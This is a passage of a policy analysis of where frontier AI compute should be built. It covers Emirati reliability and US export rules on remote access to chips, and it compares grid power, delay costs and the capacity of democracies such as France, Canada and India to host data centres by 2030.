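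The lack of a large proven case in the UAE is only modest evidence in its favour. Few advanced chips had reached the country before 2026, so few could have leaked. Prosecutors exposed the cases in the United States and Singapore by taking them to court, and reporters uncovered those in Japan and Indonesia. Neither prosecutors nor reporters are likely to expose a case at G42 in Abu Dhabi. The UAE has also been a hub for smuggling other goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States sanctioned several companies there for helping to supply Russia.

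American companies can also be a weak point. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. According to The Vanguard USA, the US government had reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access limits how much computing power a data centre anywhere can provide without a licence to a company from China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million points of "total processing performance" and says the rule also covers companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is Chinese. A supplier must apply for a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that exceeds the limit, and Jones Day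 notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that they are.

The score of a chip is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 chips.

The limit for the newer Blackwell chips is a few hundred, well under 1 per cent of the roughly 70,000 that would fill the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi.

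A customer can still do a lot below the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. On 750 H100s, the same work would take about five months. The limit counts chips at different sites together only if the sites are linked, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 750 chips at each of several unconnected sites. The company would have difficulty combining them for one large training run, but could still use them to run many copies of a finished model.

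For the UAE, the rule's most important feature is that it still applies after chips are installed. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, its owner or operator has to get permission from BIS. This applies even to G42, which needs no licence to buy the chips. Companies that already had such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

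Operators can't avoid the rule by doing the work themselves, because it also applies when a data centre trains or supplies models for a restricted company. One exception covers commercial recommendation systems, which suggest products or videos to users. A Chinese shopping site could use it to rent thousands of chips in Dubai and recommend products to its customers. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says anyone using the exception has to report it to BIS. But the same chips could run a chatbot at night, and BIS would have to rely on the operator to notice and report it.

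The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. The UAE's absence from this list is limited evidence of its reliability, because most companies there already need a licence. In the five listed countries, according to Katten, recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report every month. In the UAE, the July rule also exempts G42 and the government. The UAE therefore gets better treatment than Brazil, a democracy, mainly because Washington trusts particular Emirati institutions.

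BIS says remote access of this kind was already illegal. Its 2023 rule prohibited exports to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads that phrase to include chips whose computing power such a company merely rents. This contradicts its earlier advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services.

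The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026 by a large majority, but it stalled in the Senate. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to start again. Unless the bill becomes law, the rule depends on BIS's new reading of its powers. American law protects export-control decisions from most ordinary court challenges, so the greater risk to the rule is probably that a later administration returns to the old reading.

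Enforcement is also uncertain because Washington is divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that Trump also ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, the third such order in 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly opposed the order. His department would have to enforce the rule in the Gulf. Other governments may help with enforcement. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

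### Pax Silica and the nine partners

The UAE also joined Pax Silica in January 2026, as did Qatar. This American-led group aims to make the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres, less dependent on China. It began in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel, and India joined in February 2026.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protecting AI technology and infrastructure together. The nine are the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Saudi Arabia did not sign. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to join soon afterwards.

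The signatories promise stronger safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology that could give someone a military or intelligence advantage. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) refers to cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. Five proposed working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, would put the shared aims into practice. The declaration currently obliges the UAE to do little that it was not already doing, but it could become useful if the security group agreed on how to check a data centre's customers.

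Signing is still some evidence, because it caused minor diplomatic friction. Asked about the declaration, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that Beijing opposed exclusive groups and the division of countries along ideological lines. The second objection doesn't fit well, because Pax Silica includes two Gulf monarchies and chooses members for what they contribute and their willingness to work with Washington. Membership does little to settle questions of trust. Singapore, a founding member, signed the declaration, and the next day BIS put it on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

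### If the stakes rise or the ruler changes

The UAE's record supports trusting it with ordinary commercial clusters for a few years. It has made substantial concessions to obtain American chips, and it still needs more of them. But it made those concessions when China had no comparable chips to offer and the clusters were valuable but not decisive. No government has had to choose between keeping an agreement with an ally and controlling a machine that might outweigh every other source of power. Past loyalty is therefore weak evidence of how any government, democratic or autocratic, would choose.

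Gulf foreign policy can also change suddenly under the same rulers. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut diplomatic and transport links with Qatar, a fellow monarchy that hosts the largest American air base in the region. They restored relations in January 2021. American cloud companies relying on a connection through all three countries would have had little warning.

A change of ruler could matter more. In the 1970s Iran was one of America's closest partners in the Gulf, and the United States let the Shah buy 80 F-14s, then among the most advanced fighters in the world. It had delivered 79 when the 1979 revolution brought its enemies to power. The United States then cut off spare parts, but Iran flew some of the jets for decades. A new Emirati government that inherited a cluster could use the chips at once, though they would age faster than fighter jets.

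An ordinary succession in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would be much less dramatic. Power would probably pass to another member of the same family with the same supporters, and Leeds and colleagues found that the danger comes from a change of supporters rather than a change of leader. Neither monarchy looks close to a revolution, though few people expected one in Iran in 1977. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, is 41 and could rule for decades, which provides continuity but makes the kingdom's promises depend on one man's judgement. Chips delivered in 2027 will be obsolete before most plausible successions, but the campus will still be usable, so the agreement that governs it may have to outlast the people who made it.

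## Can democracies with spare power host the overflow?

A developer that builds at home or in another democracy avoids most of the risks of a Gulf host, if it can find enough power there in time. American companies mostly prefer to build in the United States and need other countries for whatever compute the United States can't power soon enough. Estimates of that overflow vary widely.

### Why some compute may not fit in the United States

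The United States has plenty of fuel but too few working connections to the grid. New power sources that joined the American grid in 2023 had waited five years on average, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A data centre also needs transformers to reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level its equipment can use. Zhou, in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages, half planned data centers delayed*, relays a Bloomberg report that transformers took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take up to five years. AI companies want to finish a data centre in under 18 months. American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025, so building AI at home also depends partly on China.

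Analysts disagree about how many projects these shortages will stop. Sightline Climate (2026), a data firm, counted at least 16 gigawatts of large data centres due to open worldwide in 2026, of which only about 5 were under construction early in the year. It expected 30 to 50 per cent of the year's capacity to open late. News reports turned this into a claim that nearly half of American projects faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis replied that, judging from satellite images, the two biggest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. SemiAnalysis sells a rival data set, but satellite images are good evidence of construction, and delayed projects may still be finished. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 per cent of planned capacity to come online.

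Demand for power is growing fast. S&P Global puts American data-centre capacity of all kinds at 62 gigawatts in March 2026 and projects 152 by 2030. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 gigawatts over ten years. A year earlier it expected a rise of 132, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Spare capacity is shrinking as a result. In PJM, the largest regional grid, it is projected to fall from nearly 30 per cent above expected peak demand to about 14 per cent by 2030, and in the Midwest from 11 per cent to 4, according to Kearney and McLaughlin's *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand*.

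Voters have added another obstacle. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Nearly half of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, one of the country's largest data-centre markets. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, which only another public vote can reverse. Other measures are narrower, such as a 180-day pause or a 25-megawatt cap. But even that cap excludes frontier clusters, because a one-gigawatt site is 40 times the limit.

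The votes will probably have little effect on sites already under construction. National Law Review notes that state law often protects approved projects. Before the election, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. The votes are more likely to affect sites that companies hope to open in 2029 or 2030, since many still need permits.

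*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the midterms put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity newly at risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Much of that capacity would never have been built anyway, since people in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre power requests are dropped once developers have to pay to keep them. Texas is the most worrying case, because the American reputation for speed depends heavily on it. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants an immediate moratorium, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), although she would probably need the legislature's help to impose one.

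The United States could also fit more data centres on its existing grid. Utilities size their networks for a few hours of extreme demand, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that if data centres cut their draw from the grid just 1 per cent of the time, about 88 hours a year, the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres. During those hours, operators would need to use batteries or shift work to other sites. If regulators and companies agreed on such terms quickly, much of the overflow might disappear.

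### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive to developers. It compares the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre, filled with Nvidia Blackwell chips, across ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they estimate the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance and staff, as well as taxes, the time until the first chips run, and revenue over twelve years. They also add the business's estimated remaining value at the end of that period.

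Revenue comes from renting out chips. They assume an initial price of $10 per chip-hour, which falls as newer chips appear, and assume that customers use 70 per cent of the available hours. A site of this size holds about 35,000 chips, by Just Security's count, and a month has about 730 hours, so at first it would earn

35,000 × 730 × 0.7 × $10 ≈ $179 million a month,

which is consistent with their own figure of nearly $200 million. They replace the chips every four years and discount future income by about 6 per cent a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less.

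The American data centre has a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, and each year of delay reduces it by about $550 million. That seems little for a site that can earn over $2 billion a year, but a delay postpones the costs as well as the income. Moving everything back a year at a discount rate of 6 per cent gives almost the same answer:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06) ≈ $566 million.

The result therefore depends mainly on the cost of capital. A developer that fears losing customers or research time to a rival would give more weight to avoiding delay, and one that had agreed to slow down might give it less.

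| Change at a 100-megawatt American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three months' delay | $178 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | $172 million |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
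| Hot climate instead of one like Finland's | $60 million |

A fast connection is worth more to data-centre companies than the cheap electricity and cool air that countries often advertise. Electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue under the main assumptions, so a country with expensive power could still compete if it connected data centres quickly.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use "time to power" to mean the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. They estimate 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea, 42 in Germany, and between two and three years in most of the other countries. The American figure is the average of 18 months for sites that start with their own gas generators and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid.

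Before accounting for the war with Iran, they found that a data centre in the UAE would be worth 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States. They attribute the UAE's lead largely to speed, but by their figures, speed seems to explain only part of it. If a twelve-month advantage is worth 5.5 per cent, the UAE's two-month advantage is worth about 0.9 per cent. Most of the rest presumably comes from taxes and other costs.

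The advantage is also small compared with the uncertainty about revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a chip earns the same everywhere, but calculate that 5 per cent more revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5 per cent. If an American site could charge about 2 per cent more than one in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's lead would disappear. When they checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips, prices in most countries fell within a 10 per cent band, and South Korea's were 23 per cent higher.

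They warn that much of the information is proprietary and that the trends are more reliable than any single figure. Their timelines are judgements based on completed and announced projects, and they have only moderate to low confidence in the timelines for countries outside the United States. The model also counts money year by year, which can exaggerate the effect of an extra month if it pushes a large purchase into the next year. Germany's last place looks secure because it takes 18 months longer than the United States, but the order of the leading countries could easily change.

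### What the war did to the Gulf's advantage

Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two versions of the war's effects. The milder version uses the same assumptions as Just Security's calculation, including a six-month delay, and makes a data centre in the UAE worth 1.7 per cent less than an American one. The longer-war version doubles those assumptions, to a one-year delay, a 20 per cent rise in non-computing building costs and annual insurance at 1 per cent of the investment. The UAE then falls to sixth place, 7.8 per cent behind the United States.

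The assumed insurance costs may be too low. According to one cited estimate, the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to 5 per cent of the insured amount. At that price, the insurance budget in the first scenario would cover only a tenth of a developer's investment, and the budget in the second would cover a fifth. Insurers also reduced the cover they would sell, so some owners may have had to carry the risk themselves.

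The delay is unclear, though Khazna's schedule for the first halls of Stargate UAE suggests the milder scenario. Later phases may need air defences or underground halls, and Brookings doubts that such defences would reliably stop large numbers of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. A developer planning those phases should probably expect a delay closer to the one in the longer-war scenario.

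In the second scenario, the UAE ranks sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States, so four other countries must be closer, including Finland, Canada and India. On these estimates, an American company that built in Finland instead of Texas would lose less than 8 per cent of a site's value, about as much as it would lose from a 17-month delay.

### From 100 megawatts to a gigawatt

Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a 100-megawatt data centre is no longer big enough for frontier training. Their ranking may not apply to sites ten or fifty times that size.

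One reason is that on-site gas turbines and engines let a data centre open before its grid connection is ready, which can save a year or more. This works well up to a few hundred megawatts, but an on-site supply of several gigawatts is much harder to make reliable, and few contractors have tried. A five-gigawatt cluster would use more electricity than London does on average, so most sites of that size will eventually need a strong grid. The UAE may have a larger advantage here than the model implies, because its government can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, while an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments.

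But the fastest American projects are much larger than 100 megawatts. Amazon and Anthropic's site in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 200 megawatts of chips running by December 2025. Large projects can evidently start quickly, though a developer that opens its first hall on time may still wait years to open the last one.

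The overflow can also go to sites smaller than a gigawatt. A developer can concentrate training at the few American sites with that much power, and inference is easy to divide among smaller ones. If American companies moved inference for European and Asian customers to sites of 100 or 200 megawatts in those regions, they would free up American capacity for training. Allied countries could then absorb much of the overflow without hosting any frontier training clusters.

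### Surplus energy and firm power

Governments that want data centres often advertise how much electricity they export. This shows how much energy a country has left over in a year, but a data centre needs firm power, which is available at a particular place at every hour. Dividing a year's surplus by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the largest load that it could supply if the surplus came evenly and in the right place:

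| Country | Net exports in 2024 | Equivalent constant load |
|---|---|---|
| France | About 89 TWh | 10 GW |
| Sweden | About 33 TWh | 4 GW |
| Norway | About 18 TWh | 2 GW |

In practice the usable amount is smaller. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, and the lines between a power station and a possible site may be full. The exported power also already has buyers. If France used its whole surplus for AI, Germany, Italy and Britain would need other supplies, and Europeans might pay more for electricity.

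Finland shows how much the two measures can differ. In 2024 its wholesale electricity price was below zero for hundreds of hours, mostly because of strong winds. But one evening during a cold spell that January, it rose to almost €1,900 per megawatt-hour, perhaps forty times a normal price. A data centre could have had nearly free power on many nights, but that evening it would have competed with people's heating.

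### Eight possible hosts

Canada gets about three-fifths of its electricity from hydropower, which is clean and easy to adjust, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank it just behind Finland. But its provinces control electricity, and several are rationing it. In 2025 Alberta's grid operator capped new connections for large users at 1,200 megawatts until 2028, after developers asked for more than 16,000. British Columbia decided to offer AI and other data centres 400 megawatts every two years, and Quebec decides case by case on any project above 5 megawatts. Drought also cut exports so much that in some months of 2024 Canada bought more power from the United States than it sold. Investors have proposed a 7.5-gigawatt campus in Alberta with its own gas plants, which would avoid the queue for grid connections, but they have to find turbines. Canada could host many medium-sized sites soon, but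 it could host gigawatt-scale ones only if it builds more power plants.

Norway's surplus power comes closest to being firm, because its reservoirs can hold water until electricity is needed. In July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate Norway, with a planned 230 megawatts and perhaps 290 more later. The site is near Narvik, in the north, where power is abundant and hard to move south. The main obstacle is political, because Norwegians are used to cheap electricity and resent sharing it. In January 2025 one of the two governing parties left the coalition over European energy rules. A few sites in the north would raise fewer objections than an attempt to use the whole surplus.

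Sweden exports more electricity than Norway, but it generates much of its power in the north, while most of its people and companies are in the south, and the grid can carry only so much between them. The investor Brookfield plans a 750-megawatt AI centre in the south, at Strängnäs, near Stockholm. It expects to spread its investment over ten to fifteen years, so only part of the site is likely to exist by 2030. The north has room for more AI centres, although steel and battery makers have hoped to use the same electricity.

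Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute Finland's speed to its parallel review of permits and its spare wind energy. Google plans a large investment there. Finland produces roughly as much electricity in a year as it uses, so a gigawatt of demand that continues through every winter night would need new firm generation or more imports from Sweden. Transmission lines are also a bottleneck. Finland is a good host for sites that can reduce their load on the coldest days.

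France is the most plausible place in Europe for a gigawatt campus. It has the largest electricity surplus in Europe, and most of its electricity comes from nuclear plants that run day and night. Its government has found twelve sites where the land permits are already in place, and four near power stations where a data centre could connect almost at once. The best-known plan is for a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris. One of its main investors is Abu Dhabi's MGX, so Emirati money may help pay for the leading democratic alternative to building in the Emirates. French nuclear power is not always dependable, however. In 2022 corrosion shut down so many reactors that France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years.

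Australia has sun and land but had no major AI chip cluster known to be operating in June 2026, when Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their paper. In December 2025, OpenAI and the data-centre company NextDC agreed to plan a campus of about 550 megawatts in Sydney. Australia can't import power from neighbours when the sun sets, so each new site needs batteries, wind or gas. This is expensive but possible. The UAE is doing it with a solar project that combines 5.2 gigawatts of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply one gigawatt around the clock. Copyright is another obstacle to training in Australia, because the government ruled out an exception for AI developers in October 2025.

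Japan's copyright law is unusually permissive about AI training, but the country has hardly any spare electricity and imports most of its fuel. Its eastern and western halves also run their grids at different frequencies, which limits how much power one half can send the other. Phillips-Robins and colleagues did not include Japan in their model. SoftBank is converting a former television-panel factory near Osaka into an AI data centre of about 150 megawatts. Restarting nuclear reactors will help, but Japan will need most of that power for its own factories and data centres. It is therefore better suited to serving Japanese customers than to taking overflow from America.

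India is the only one of the eight that could one day host tens of gigawatts. It generated about 1,900 terawatt-hours in 2023 and added about 24 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. Google plans to spend $15 billion on a gigawatt-scale AI centre in the port city of Visakhapatnam. India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a waste of public money because faster grid connections would attract companies more cheaply. They estimate that a grid-connected site in India would take 39 months, and that cutting a year from this would move the country from fifth to second place in their ranking. A new transmission line between states takes 30 to 36 months to build, and land disputes can add years. Some also dispute whether India counts as a democracy.

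### Slow permits, unwilling neighbours and Washington

Several democracies have moved slowly even when they wanted AI clusters. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories", planned sites with about 100,000 chips each. By December, OpenAI's Texas site was running roughly that many, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. By June 2026, nobody had started building a gigafactory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that governments chose these procedures and can change them. Britain's AI Growth Zones, for example, aim to bring grid connections forward by up to five years. France's prepared sites are more convincing evidence because much of the work on them is already complete.

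Residents of allied democracies can object to data centres too. The clearest warning comes from Ireland, where data centres used more than a fifth of the country's electricity by 2024 and the grid operator had in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. Other hosts may reach similar limits once the first few large sites open. Spreading clusters over several countries would reduce the burden on each, and developers can afford to share their gains. If a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site $550 million, its owner would benefit from offering a town $100 million for a quick decision. IBTimes UK reported that Trump told American communities, "They have plenty of money. Take it." Money may settle complaints about electricity bills, but it won't satisfy people who dislike AI itself.

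Some potential hosts no longer trust the United States. Canadians and Finns may hesitate to give scarce electricity to American companies when Washington can threaten their trade or forbid a company to serve them. They could ask for local ownership, a guaranteed share of the computing power or a promise that the site will keep running during a dispute. American companies should be able to accept most of these terms, which are milder than what an autocratic host could simply take. Hosting would also give an allied government some leverage over Washington.

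Trump's threatened tax on data centres abroad is harder to answer. In the model, even a tax worth 5 or 6 per cent of a site's value would cost about as much as a year's delay, and it could cancel out the reason for building in Finland. The tax would matter less for real overflow, because a company with no American site available would still earn more by paying it than by leaving its chips in a warehouse. But a very high tax or an outright ban would stop the overflow too. Developers decide years ahead, so the uncertainty alone could delay projects in allied countries.

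### How much by 2030?

The United States would need 75 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030 to keep its present share of the worldwide capacity that Epoch AI forecasts. The same share of the AI chips sold by 2025 comes to about 22 gigawatts, so it would have to add around 53. As a rough estimate, the overflow would be about 13 gigawatts if a quarter of that failed to open in time, and about 26 if half failed, as the lower end of Goldman Sachs's forecast implies.

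The eight hosts probably can't take that much. The ranges below are judgements based on announced projects, rationing and the usual delays. A careful study of each grid could change any of them considerably.

| Host | Plausible AI capacity added by 2030 |
|---|---|
| France | 1.5 to 4 GW |
| India | 1 to 3 GW |
| Canada | 1 to 2 GW |
| Finland | 0.5 to 1.5 GW |
| Australia | 0.5 to 1.5 GW |
| Japan | 0.4 to 1 GW |
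| Norway | 0.3 to 0.8 GW |
| Sweden | 0.3 to 0.8 GW |
| Total | About 5 to 15 GW |

Local companies and governments will want some of this capacity. If they took a third, about 4 to 10 gigawatts would remain for the overflow. That would cover three-quarters of the smaller overflow estimate at best, and about a seventh of the larger one at worst. Without India, 3 to 8 gigawatts would be available.

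The Gulf has limits too. Running five gigawatts all year, the full size of the Abu Dhabi campus, takes

5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 TWh,

or between 5 and 6 per cent of the 800 or so that the Gulf states generated in 2023. They could supply that. An overflow of 26 gigawatts would take about 228 terawatt-hours, more than a quarter of their output, and would require a huge programme of new power plants in a region that Iran can reach with missiles.

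By 2030, democracies with spare power could therefore probably host about as much overflow as the full Abu Dhabi campus would, though at smaller sites spread across several countries. That would be enough to replace the Gulf but not to make up for a large American shortfall. If the United States builds only half of what it needs, some clusters will open late wherever companies try to put them.
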